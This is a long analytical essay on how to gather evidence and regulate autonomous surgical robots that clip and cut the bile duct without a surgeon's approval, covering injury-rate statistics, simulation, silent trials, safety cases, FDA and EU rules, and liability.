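Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small studies that move a treatment from animal to human testing. They warn against calling a treatment harmless because a few patients were unharmed. They also accept lower confidence at this stage, since a larger trial will follow. At 90% confidence, the bound for eight operations falls to 25%, which is still far too high a risk for a patient.

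For longer series, p is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. The approximation works well above about 30 operations. In *How to do it*, a thyroid surgeon recommends it for telling patients about the risk of complications that have not yet occurred in the surgeon's own operations.

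| Operations without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in about 0.2% of gallbladder removals, so 0.3% is a lenient benchmark for a rare serious injury. Showing that a robot stays below 0.3% takes about 1,000 operations without an injury, and showing that it stays below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

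Such a test would also reject most robots that are exactly as safe as surgeons. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.2% has only a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A fairer test would allow some injuries and require more operations. The upper bound on the injury rate drops below 0.3% after about 1,580 operations with one injury, or about 2,100 with two.

These figures all assume that somebody would notice an injury. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients whenever a study reports no harm. This matters a great deal for bile duct injuries, because surgeons discover only 15–30% of them during the operation. If a trial counted only the injuries discovered during surgery, and these were a quarter of the total, 1,000 operations without a known injury would be compatible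 with a true rate of 1.2%.

### Seventeen tasks in a row

Engineers often report reliability per task, which looks much better than reliability per operation. SRT-H's step contains 17 tasks. If each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 17 succeed in

0.99¹⁷ = 84%

of operations. With 99.9% per task, the figure is 98.3%. To keep total failures to 0.3%, each task would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time, which allows one failure in roughly 5,700 tasks.

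Multiplying the success rates of separate steps assumes that the steps are independent, which is often wrong. Nelson and colleagues tested their suturing robot on three parts of its benchmark separately and found an average success rate of about 73%. If the parts were independent, the robot could complete all three at most 39% of the time. It completed the full sequence 25% of the time. With only 20 attempts, the shortfall could be chance, but it is what one would expect if a slightly botched task makes the next one harder. Dependence can also mean that errors affect fewer patients than they would if the steps were independent, for example when all the errors fall on the same few inflamed gallbladders.

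Recovering from errors makes some tasks more reliable, but it can't undo a bad cut. Suppose that every task goes wrong 1% of the time at the first attempt. Fifteen of SRT-H's tasks are grasps, clips and returns. If the robot notices and corrects 95% of the errors in these tasks, which is a generous assumption for clips, each fails only 0.05% of the time, and all 15 succeed in 99.3% of operations. The two cuts each succeed 99% of the time, so both succeed in 98.0% of operations. The whole step then succeeds in 97.3% of operations, compared with 84% without recovery, and about three quarters of the remaining failures are bad cuts.

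Even if the robot recovered from every error outside the cuts, its overall success rate would rise only to 98.0%. To bring failures down to 0.3%, each cut would have to succeed about 99.85% of the time. A robot's success rate can therefore rise steeply as it gets better at correcting itself, even if its cuts are no safer than before.

### Counting cuts instead of patients

The robot that removed artificial kidney tumours made 77 cuts over eight operations without leaving tumour at the surface. Seventy-seven independent successes would give an upper bound of

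1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%

which looks eight times better than 31%. But 3.8% is a failure rate per cut, and the robot made almost ten cuts per tumour. A robot that failed in 3.8% of its cuts would fail in about 31% of its operations, so counting cuts has gained nothing for the patient.

The 3.8% is also too low as a rate per cut, because cuts in the same kidney depend on each other. If the software places a tumour 4 mm too deep, the error is likely to affect several cuts in a row. Statisticians make a rough correction for this with

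effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of cuts, m is the average number per operation, and ρ measures how alike the cuts in one operation are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all succeed or all fail together).

| ρ | Effective number of cuts | Upper bound per cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 19% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

Nobody has measured ρ for this robot. The eight phantoms also came from scans of only four patients. If success depends mainly on the patient's anatomy, the experiment has four independent results, and the bound is 53%.

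A supervisor approved every one of these cuts, so all the bounds describe the robot and the supervisor together. The successful operations provide no bound for unapproved cuts.

### Comparing the robot with surgeons

A trial that counts patients can still mislead if it leaves out the harder cases. Major bile duct injuries are about three times as common in emergency operations as in planned ones, so a company could make its robot look safe by choosing easy cases. Nagy and Haidegger describe the same problem in judging surgeons, where a beginner who operates only on fairly healthy patients may have a lower death rate than an expert who accepts frail ones. Randomly assigning patients to the robot or to a surgeon avoids this problem.

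The natural design is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the robot is worse than surgeons by more than a chosen margin, δ. The approximate number of patients in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates in the two groups. Setting z₁ at 1.645 means that a robot worse by the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing. Setting z₂ at 0.84 gives a robot that is as safe as surgeons an 80% chance of passing. With injury rates of 0.3% in both groups and a margin of 0.3 percentage points,

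n = 6.18 × 0.00598 / 0.000009 ≈ 4,100

so the trial needs about 8,200 patients, of whom about 25 would be injured.

That margin is hard to defend because it would accept any increase in the injury rate short of doubling. With 800,000 gallbladder removals a year in the United States, an extra 0.3 percentage points would mean 2,400 more people injured each year. A margin of 0.1 points would be easier to justify, but the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the trial would need about 37,000 patients per group. Showing that a robot halves the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.15%, would take about 12,300 per group.

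Finding 8,200 patients is possible because surgeons remove so many gallbladders. The harder problem is that 4,100 of those patients would undergo unapproved cuts before anyone knew whether the cuts were safe. Most ideas for reducing this burden involve gathering some of the evidence elsewhere first.

### Simulated operations and the Cosmos-H models

A simulator can run thousands of operations without risk to anyone. Conventional simulators use the laws of physics to calculate how objects move, but they handle soft, wet tissue poorly. A newer kind, called a world model, is a video generator that learns from recordings to predict what the camera will show after a given movement.

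In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) built a world model for the research version of the da Vinci. The simulation starts from one real image. The robot's policy responds with a series of movements, and the world model generates the next 12 images, a little over a second of video. The policy then responds to the last image, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A separate program labels the resulting video a success or a failure.

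They compared the results with those of a real robot on four suturing tasks, using three policies at two stages of training. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.76, where 1 would mean that they lie on a straight line. But the simulated rates were about 15 percentage points too high on average. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. A version trained only on successful recordings gave rates 33 points too high when people judged the videos.

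Zbinden and colleagues also tried a one-camera version of SRT-H on pig gallbladders. It succeeded in seven of nine attempts on the real robot and eight of nine in the simulator, and in both it cut the cystic duct in two of three attempts. The agreement is encouraging, but nine attempts are too few to tell whether the simulator is excellent or mediocre.

The Cosmos-H simulator of Nelson and colleagues extends the method to nine types of robot. They tested it by replaying recorded movements for about seven seconds and comparing the generated images with the real video, pixel by pixel. The match was worse for tissue than for benchtop scenes. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't measure whether the instruments are in the right place or whether the tissue reacts plausibly. It also doesn't test whether a policy that succeeds in the simulator succeeds on a robot.

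Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, made that comparison for a faster model derived from Cosmos-H, again on suturing pads. Over all four tasks the correlation was 0.70, but it varied greatly between them:

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success |
|---|---|
| Driving the needle through the pad | 0.77 |
| Picking up the needle | 0.67 |
| Tying the knot | −0.24 |
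| Handing the needle over | −0.39 |

For the last two tasks, policies that did better in the simulator tended to do worse in reality. Each figure is based on only six versions of the policies, so the exact values mean little. The faster model sometimes generated a false shape for a thread that crossed over itself, which probably explains part of the failure. The overall correlation of 0.70 doesn't reveal the problem with these two tasks, because a simulator can have a good pooled correlation just by predicting which tasks are hard.

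Correlation is also a poor measure for robots that are nearly good enough for patients. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and every robot worth testing on people would succeed more than 99% of the time. For these robots, the absolute error matters instead. A million simulated operations without an injury would put the simulated injury rate below 0.0003%, but this is weak evidence of safety if the simulator's success rates can be wrong by 12 or 15 percentage points, which is 40 to 50 times the 0.3% injury rate in question.

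Few researchers have measured how much success rates differ between simulation and real robots. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found only seven paired comparisons among 220 studies. The real robot's success rate ranged from 10 percentage points above the simulated rate to 50 points below it.

Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Nelson and colleagues used the earlier simulator to discard weak versions of their policy before spending time on the real robot. If a simulated robot cuts the wrong tube, engineers can investigate why, but it may avoid that mistake only because the training videos contained no patient whose ducts looked alike.

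### Phantoms and animals

Phantoms remove the doubt about whether the robot's movements are physically possible, and researchers can cut them open afterwards to measure every error. They can also include far more difficult cases than an ordinary series of patients would. Suppose that the main bile duct looks just like the cystic duct in 0.5% of patients. A trial of 1,000 patients would include about five of them. A laboratory could instead cast 300 phantoms with exactly this anatomy. If the robot never cut the wrong duct in any of them, its failure rate in such cases would be below 1%, so this illusion would injure at most

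0.5% × 1% = 0.005%

of all patients. A few hundred tests would have produced a bound that would otherwise take about 60,000 ordinary operations.

The argument assumes that the illusion occurs in 0.5% of patients, that the phantoms deceive the robot as real tissue would, and that no other kind of difficult case matters. Tests on the phantoms can't establish any of these. Way and colleagues' videos document one illusion well, but a robot's camera software may be prone to others that no surgeon has experienced, and nobody would know to make silicone phantoms that reproduce them.

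Tests on living animals add bleeding, breathing and tissue that reacts to heat. Short of operating on people, they are the only way to see whether a robot can cope after cutting an artery. But laboratory pigs are young and healthy, and their gallbladders are rarely inflamed, so they lack the conditions in which surgeons make their worst mistakes. Animal studies will also stay too small to rule out rare problems, though they can expose common ones. Thirty operations without an injury, a large study by the standards of this field, would leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the injury rate.

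### Near misses as a substitute for injuries

A trial can also be smaller if it counts something more frequent than injuries. Suppose that for every injury there are 20 near misses, such as an attempt to clip the wrong duct that someone stops in time. An injury rate of 0.3% then corresponds to a near-miss rate of 6%. With a margin of 6 percentage points, which again allows the rate to double, the formula gives about 190 patients per group instead of 4,100.

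Counting near misses instead of injuries can reduce the number of trials needed only if near misses lead to injuries equally often for robots and surgeons. If one in twenty of surgeons' near misses led to an injury and one in ten of a robot's did, the robot would injure twice as many patients at the same near-miss rate. There is good reason to expect such differences, because SRT-H's self-corrections mostly concerned poor approaches that would have done little harm, whereas the surgeons who cut the main bile duct often worked smoothly. If a robot's injuries also come from confident mistakes, its near-miss rate will mainly reflect its clumsiness rather than its risk of injuring patients.

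Trials that measure a convenient outcome can miss most of a decline in the important one. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to assist in open surgery by taking over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. On a phantom, the robot gripped the retractor in 90% of attempts and kept the tissue properly exposed in 78%. Without practice in recovering from errors, its grip rate was 12 percentage points lower, at 78%, but its exposure rate was 44 points lower, at 34%.

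For a gallbladder robot, a better substitute measure would be how often it chooses the wrong duct, whether or not someone stops it from placing the clip. Researchers could check each choice against an X-ray of the ducts. This would count the mistake behind most major injuries, but not slips, burns or clips that come loose.

### Silent trials

A robot can make such choices without touching the patient. In a silent trial, a surgeon operates as usual while the robot's software analyzes the same images and records which tube it would clip, where, and when it would begin. Nobody in the operating room sees its choices. Afterwards, researchers compare them with the X-ray, the surgeon's actions and the patient's recovery.

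This is probably the easiest strong evidence to get, because it uses real patients, including those with inflamed gallbladders and unusual arteries, at almost no risk to them. If the software chose the right duct in all of 3,000 operations, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.1%. Testing could start with existing recordings, such as Nelson and colleagues' collection, which includes 80 hours of gallbladder removals with one commercial robot. If an operation takes about an hour, that is around 80 patients, enough for a bound of about 3.7% with no errors.

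A silent trial provides much less evidence about what happens once the robot acts. The software receives a view that the surgeon prepared by dissecting the tissue and choosing how hard to pull it. If the software operated by itself, its own poor dissection could create the illusion that misleads it. The recording also can't show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently from the surgeon. If the software would have clipped two minutes before the surgeon did, for example, we can't tell whether that clip would have held or what the robot would have done next.

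The same illusion can mislead both the software and the surgeon, so their agreement doesn't show that a choice was correct. Researchers should count a choice as correct only if the X-ray or the patient's recovery confirms it. They should also pay special attention to the few operations in which the surgeon caused an injury.

### Releasing a robot in stages

The IDEAL framework, which surgeons and research methodologists published in 2009, sets out how a new operation should move from its first patient to general use. Its five stages are Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. A later addition covers laboratory and animal work before the first patient. The framework doesn't set the number of patients, so the numbers in the table are only an illustration for a gallbladder robot.

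| Stage | Purpose | Robot operations | Highest injury rate compatible with no injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Try the procedure on the first few patients | 5 | 45% |
| Development | Improve it while reporting every case | 30 | 9.5% |
| Exploration | Use a settled version in several hospitals and prepare a trial | 300 | 1.0% |
| Assessment | Compare it with current practice, usually in a randomised trial | 4,100 | 0.07% |
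| Long-term study | Follow routine use for rare and late harm | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The stages limit how many people an unsafe robot can hurt, provided there is a rule for stopping. One rule might be to pause after a second major injury in the first 100 operations. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.3% would trigger this rule about 4% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would trigger it about 80% of the time.

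For a robot that chooses its own steps, each stage also needs a rule about approval. The first three stages could reasonably require a surgeon's approval before every clip and cut. But 335 approved operations without an injury could mean either that the robot was safe or that the surgeon caught its mistakes, and the robot would still have made no unapproved cuts when the trial began. The approved stages would be much more informative if the surgeon marked the duct before seeing the robot's choice and an X-ray settled any disagreement. They would then also serve as a silent trial, but one in which the robot did the dissection instead of the surgeon.

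### When the software changes

A bound applies to the version of the robot that was tested. Suppose a company completes 3,000 operations without an injury but replaces the robot's policy after every 1,000. If the three versions were effectively different robots, the current one has a bound of 0.3%, not 0.1%, and the next one will start with no operations. Usually the versions have a lot in common, so some of the old evidence still applies, but nobody can tell how much from the size of the change.

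The software of Wang and colleagues' retractor robot normally blacks out everything in the image except the retractor. When the team retrained it without this mask, its success rate at gripping fell from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the real robot. A company that tested such an update only in simulation could have judged the drop acceptable and released that version.

Even if the software stays the same, earlier trials become weaker evidence of safety as the hardware changes. During Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the instruments wore and the team had to replace cameras with slightly different ones. One of the older policies they tested for comparison did worse than in its original study, which they attribute to these changes. Their own policy seemed less affected, though they had no earlier results for it under the original conditions.

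Regulators can agree in advance to certain kinds of update, but each new version still has to be tested on enough operations. Recordings from silent trials can replace some of these operations. A company that has kept the images from 3,000 operations can run each new version on all of them overnight and check every choice of duct against the known anatomy. The engineers must not have used these recordings to train or adjust the new version, or the results will look better than they should. Recorded tissue can't respond to new movements, so a change in how the robot dissects or cuts would still require new operations.

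## Safety cases, regulation and responsibility

A trial gives an injury rate for one version of a robot in one group of patients. Someone still has to weigh that rate together with the bench tests, the robot's own checks and the emergency arrangements to decide whether the robot may cut without approval. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and oil industries make such decisions with a safety case, commonly defined as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Making that argument for a robot first requires a list of the ways it could do harm.

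### Finding the ways a cut can go wrong

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to trace how a hazard leads to harm. For example, closing scissors are a hazard, having the main bile duct between the blades is a hazardous situation, and a severed duct is the harm. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and reduces any risk that exceeds limits it set beforehand. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information and revising its estimates.

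The standard ranks safer design first among the ways to reduce a risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. A lock on the scissors that only a surgeon's approval can open is a protective measure. A company that replaced the lock with a line in the manual telling the surgeon to watch closely would be relying on a warning, the weakest kind of safeguard.

Manufacturers often search for hazards by asking how each component might fail. This could easily miss the typical bile duct injury, in which the camera works, the scissors work and the wrong duct gets cut. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes an alternative, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed to find unsafe interactions between components that all function correctly. It has four steps:

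1. Define the accidents to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Find out what could cause each unsafe command.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that in the third step the analyst considers four possibilities: the command is not given, is given when it causes harm, is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or runs too long or stops too soon. The table applies these to the command "divide the duct".

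| How the command is unsafe | Example | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The main bile duct is between the blades | Two separate sources must agree on which duct it is |
| Not given | The robot waits without telling anyone, and the surgeon pulls on a gallbladder that is still attached | The robot reports any delay and shows that the duct is intact |
| Too early | Only one clip is on the side that stays in the patient | The scissors stay locked until the clips are in place |
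| Too late | The tissue has slipped since the robot checked it | Each check expires after a second or two |
| Stopped too soon | The duct is half cut and leaks bile | The robot makes its last check before the blades touch the duct, then completes the cut |
| Continued too long | The blades go on to cut the artery behind the duct | The controller limits how far the blades travel |

An emergency stop usually halts a machine immediately, but the robot has to complete the cut, so its designers must decide in advance what the stop button does at each moment.

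Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, applied STPA to RAVEN II, a teleoperated research robot. Their analysis included commands that the robot receives but doesn't carry out. For example, if the scissors were blunt, the robot might move on as though it had cut the duct. To test RAVEN II's safeguards, they ran 2,146 experiments in which they inserted faults into its software while it replayed a recorded surgical movement. Most faults either had no visible effect or crashed the system before the team had fully recorded what happened. For a robot that chooses its own steps, the most informative fault to insert would probably be a false label. Engineers could swap the names of the two ducts in the software, let the robot operate on a phantom, and see whether anything prevents the wrong cut.

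### A safety case for one cut

Suppose a company wants to support the claim "this robot may divide the cystic duct without approval in defined patients". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) builds a similar case for an insulin pump and begins by defining each term in the claim. "This robot" has to mean one version of the software with one set of instruments. "Defined patients" might mean adults with gallstones who are having a planned operation and have no severe inflammation. The company also needs a limit for acceptable risk, such as the rate at which surgeons cause major bile duct injury in the same kind of patient. For planned operations, that rate is about 0.1%, half the overall rate.

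The claim then breaks down into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What exists | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot identifies the right duct | Choices in thousands of real operations, checked against X-rays | Software that judges the anatomy, often wrongly; no published silent trial of a robot's choice of duct | A group of patients in whom the robot chooses the main duct |
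| The starting conditions hold | The rate of false confirmations per operation, in several hospitals | One calibrated test on recorded video | A hospital whose patients or cameras differ from those in the test |
| The robot cuts accurately | Measured cuts in living animals, with bleeding and breathing | SRT-H's 16 successful cuts on dead tissue | Cuts that go astray when the tissue moves |
| Someone notices errors | Planted errors, such as a loose clip, and follow-up of every patient | Surgeons discover 15–30% of bile duct injuries during the operation; no figure for robots | Injuries that come to light only after the patient goes home |
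| Rescue is available | Timed drills in which a surgeon takes over during a bleed, and access to a repair specialist | Better repair results from specialists; no timings for surgical takeovers | A supervisor who is in another room or out of practice |

The first three claims concern preventing errors, and the last two concern limiting the damage. Good rescue can't make up for poor prevention. Suppose that misidentification spoils 0.10% of operations, an early start 0.05% and a slip of the blades another 0.05%. If someone notices a quarter of these errors in time, and rescue prevents lasting harm in 60% of those, the rate of lasting harm is

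0.20% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.60) = 0.17%

Noticing and rescue together lower the rate by only 0.03 percentage points. Halving misidentification alone would lower it by about 0.04 points. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the first claim, which has the least evidence.

Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge, which other authors call defeaters. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded operation in which the robot chose the main duct. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the radiologist who read the X-rays already knew which duct the robot had chosen, the radiologist's agreement with the robot would be much weaker evidence, even if the robot was right every time.

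He also recommends separating the argument about risk from the argument for trusting the evidence. "The scissors lock when the two sources disagree" belongs in the risk argument, and "qualified staff tested the lock" belongs in the argument about evidence. When a safety case mixes the two, readers can struggle to find out why the patient is supposed to be safe.

### Assuring the learned part

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the parts of a system that learn from data. It has six stages: defining what the component must do for safety, turning this into measurable requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to software that brakes a car for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence.

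For a gallbladder robot, the first stage might start from the rule that the robot must not cut the main bile duct in more than 0.1% of operations. The limit for the learned component depends on the other safeguards. If a surgeon approves each cut and catches 80% of the wrong ones, the software can choose the wrong duct in up to 0.5% of operations and still meet the rule. If the company removes the approval step, that limit drops to 0.1%. The unchanged software then has to meet a requirement five times as strict, and the developers must repeat the later stages.

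The data stage might have drawn attention to the abnormal organs that SRT-H's team discarded. In a safety case, the developers would have to show either that the robot can handle such anatomy or that something else prevents it from operating on patients who have it.

Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component and assume that the component's safety requirements are correct, so the method can't determine what injury rate is acceptable. It is also designed mainly for supervised learning from a fixed dataset. It suits software that labels ducts in an image, but is less suited to a policy such as SRT-H's, because each movement changes the next image.

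### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Leveson makes the same criticism of safety cases in general, and adds that companies often write them after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much. According to *All we can do is find problems* (Surfing Complexity, 2020), which reports on one of her talks, she considers it futile to use hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe.

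Independent review may not remove confirmation bias from safety cases. A critic on a system-safety mailing list, in a message headed *NYTimes*, argues that reviewers share the authors' bias, and prefers detailed rules based on past experience. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

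Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, call confirmation bias a credible risk but reject the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end. To counter this bias, Hawkins proposes challenging each claim as soon as someone adds it, before building anything on it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and proposes a "countercase", a complete argument that the top claim is false. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that an unsystematic search for defeaters can itself be biased. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues therefore propose a standard form for recording each defeater in *Defeater Cards* (2026).

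These remedies are sensible, though it's hard to know how well they work. The critics' alternative, rules based on experience, has a bigger problem here because no robot has made unapproved cuts of this kind in patients. A countercase seems particularly suitable for surgery. The company could pay a separate team to argue that the robot will cut the main bile duct of a patient whose anatomy looks normal, and give the team the recordings, the software and a bonus for every convincing example.

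### Removing approval in stages

If the safety case held up, a hospital could phase out the surgeon's approval in stages. The table shows one possible order, starting from a robot that needs approval for every step.

| Stage | What happens | Before this stage begins | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reversible tasks | The robot moves the camera and holds tissue aside by itself; the surgeon approves every clip, cut and use of heat | Animal tests of gripping and letting go | Torn tissue, or a view that misled the surgeon |
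| 2. Irreversible tasks with a veto period | The robot announces each clip and cut and waits for an objection | A silent trial that meets the injury target; surgeons who catch planted errors | An attempt on the wrong duct, or surgeons who begin to miss planted errors |
| 3. Irreversible tasks without approval | The robot clips and cuts while a surgeon in the room can take over | A trial against surgeons, and timed rescue drills | A wrong cut, an update that affects duct recognition, or a sharp rise in calls for help |

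In the first stage, the surgeon approves each cut from a view the robot arranged, so the surgeon would be wise to move the gallbladder and look from another side before approving the first clip.

The second stage may be the weakest part of the plan, since a year without objections could mean either that the robot was always right or that surgeons had stopped paying attention. Planting errors while the instruments are locked would help show which.

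In the third stage, the conditions for moving back have to allow for a few injuries. A network of hospitals that did 10,000 operations a year with a robot exactly at the 0.1% limit would expect ten wrong cuts a year. After each one, the robot should need a surgeon's approval again while investigators study the recording, but the programme shouldn't end automatically.

Injuries can also be discovered too late to serve as a warning. Suppose the network does 200 operations a week and a bad update raises the rate of wrong cuts to 1%, or two patients a week. If surgeons notice a quarter of the injuries during the operation and the rest are discovered a month later, the first injury will be noticed after two weeks on average, when about four patients have been injured. Checking every choice of duct against an X-ray on the same day would usually reveal the problem after the first injury.

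No published plan seems to remove a surgeon's approval of cuts in this way. The closest proposal is Chirurgie 4.0, a French scheme that began in the innovation commission of the Académie nationale de chirurgie and is presented by Gumbs and colleagues. It describes six levels of progress for an operating room, from paper records to a network of hospitals that learn from each other's data. Monitoring would automatically suspend a system at certain thresholds, but the surgeon keeps final authority at every level. Lee and colleagues call for benchmarks that a robot should meet before it moves from one level of autonomy to the next, but they don't specify them. Nobody has tested whether surgeons make good use of a veto period, or whether they can competently resume approving cuts after a year without doing so.

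### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, an FDA official's presentation from August, sets out the main routes to market:

- A 510(k) submission has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale.
- A De Novo request is for a moderate-risk device that has no predicate. If the FDA grants it, the device can become a predicate for others.
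- Premarket approval, for Class III, requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

Lee and colleagues counted 49 surgical robots, all in Class II. Forty-four came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. In July the FDA (2026) also put OTTAVA, a Johnson & Johnson robot built into an operating table, in Class II through a De Novo request.

A robot that cuts without a surgeon's approval would be hard to clear through the FDA's 510(k) route. A new device may differ technically from its predicate, the existing device it is compared with, but not in ways that raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and removing the surgeon's approval clearly does. Agler warns that an autonomous machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it, and that a Class II device may require premarket approval once a company adds autonomy. The FDA hasn't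 announced a rule for surgical robots.

Lee and colleagues also worry about "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each cleared by comparison with the last, adds up to a very different device. A company might first get clearance for a robot that steers the camera, then one that holds tissue, then one that places clips. They also note that premarket approval takes much more time and money than clearance, which could shut out small companies. Despite these drawbacks, requiring it seems justified for robots that make irreversible cuts without a surgeon's approval.

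The FDA has also cleared robots for operations common in cancer patients on the basis of 30 days of follow-up, according to its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. Similar follow-up for a gallbladder robot would miss many narrowed bile ducts.

*Citizen Petition* (2026), filed in February, asks the FDA to withdraw its December 2025 clearance of a da Vinci model for a type of mastectomy until there are long-term data on cancer. The FDA still states on its page that it has authorised no robotic device for mastectomy, but this statement appears to be out of date.

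Companies can obtain permission for some future updates in advance. The FDA has issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", according to a white paper from SAGES. In such a plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Retraining the software to recognise ducts in a wider range of patients might qualify, if the plan specified the test and the pass mark. Removing the surgeon's approval should need a new application, because it changes who decides whether the robot proceeds.

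### Does a robot that decides practise medicine?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices but generally not the practice of medicine, and the states license doctors. Deciding when a gallbladder is ready for clipping has so far required a licence, and Lee and colleagues report concern that regulators may come to treat robots that make this decision as practising medicine. They suggest that medical societies, regulators and engineers work out together how to evaluate these robots.

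One response, argued for in a JAMA article cited by Gumbs and colleagues, is to license autonomous clinical AI and reassess it continuously, instead of approving it once as a device. This suits software that changes, and a licensing board could suspend the licence quickly. But an exam for doctors works partly because a person who can identify a duct in 50 varied cases can usually identify it in the next one. That assumption is much weaker for a learned policy, so the licence would have to cover only one step in one group of patients with one version of the software. Suspending it would also stop the robot in every hospital at once, so each hospital would need enough surgeons who still do the operation themselves.

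### European law and the standard for surgical robots

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires outside certification for all but the lowest-risk devices. Its Rule 22 puts a powered therapeutic device in the highest risk class, III, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device treats the patient. The rule gives automatic defibrillators as an example. A robot that identifies a duct and cuts it on that basis arguably belongs in the same class. Gumbs and colleagues object that the regulation rests on the assumption that a device stays the same after certification, whereas a learning system may drift or get worse without anyone noticing. SAGES makes much the same complaint about device classes in the United States.

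The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need outside certification. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Those products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act. Gumbs and colleagues are surveying French surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers on whether surgery needs its own guidelines for applying the Act.

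Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight. The person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it, for instance with a stop button, and developers must help that person stay aware of automation bias. For most systems, including surgical robots, the article doesn't require a person to approve each action first. A gallbladder robot with an attentive supervisor and a stop button might comply, although the supervisor would have less than a second to stop the scissors from cutting a duct once they began to close.

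IEC 80601-2-77 is a technical standard for robotically assisted surgical equipment, first published in 2019. It deals with the safety of the machine, such as preventing an arm from moving when it shouldn't. A robot could probably meet the standard and still cut the wrong duct because its software commanded it to, so compliance would be necessary but would do little to support the first claim in the safety case.

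### Who is liable?

Surgeons currently bear most of the responsibility because they control or approve what the robot does. In the United States, an injured patient can sue the surgeon for negligent care and the hospital for poor training or maintenance. Claims against the manufacturer usually allege a defective design or inadequate warnings.

If a surgeon approved the cut, the manufacturer can argue that the surgeon made the decision. Without that approval, it is hard to say what the surgeon did wrong, other than failing to stop the robot in time. Blaming the surgeon for not doing what hardly anyone could do would be unfair and would give the manufacturer less reason to make the robot safer. Gumbs and colleagues want surgeons, institutions and manufacturers to share responsibility but don't explain how to divide it. A reasonable starting point would be to hold the manufacturer responsible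 for the robot's choice of duct, the hospital for selecting suitable patients and keeping a rescuer ready, and the surgeon for what happens after taking over.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market, blocks many state-law claims that a device's design or warnings were inadequate. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route don't have the same protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for robots that cut without a surgeon approving each step, the robots would be better tested, but patients might find it harder to sue the makers.

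By contrast, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

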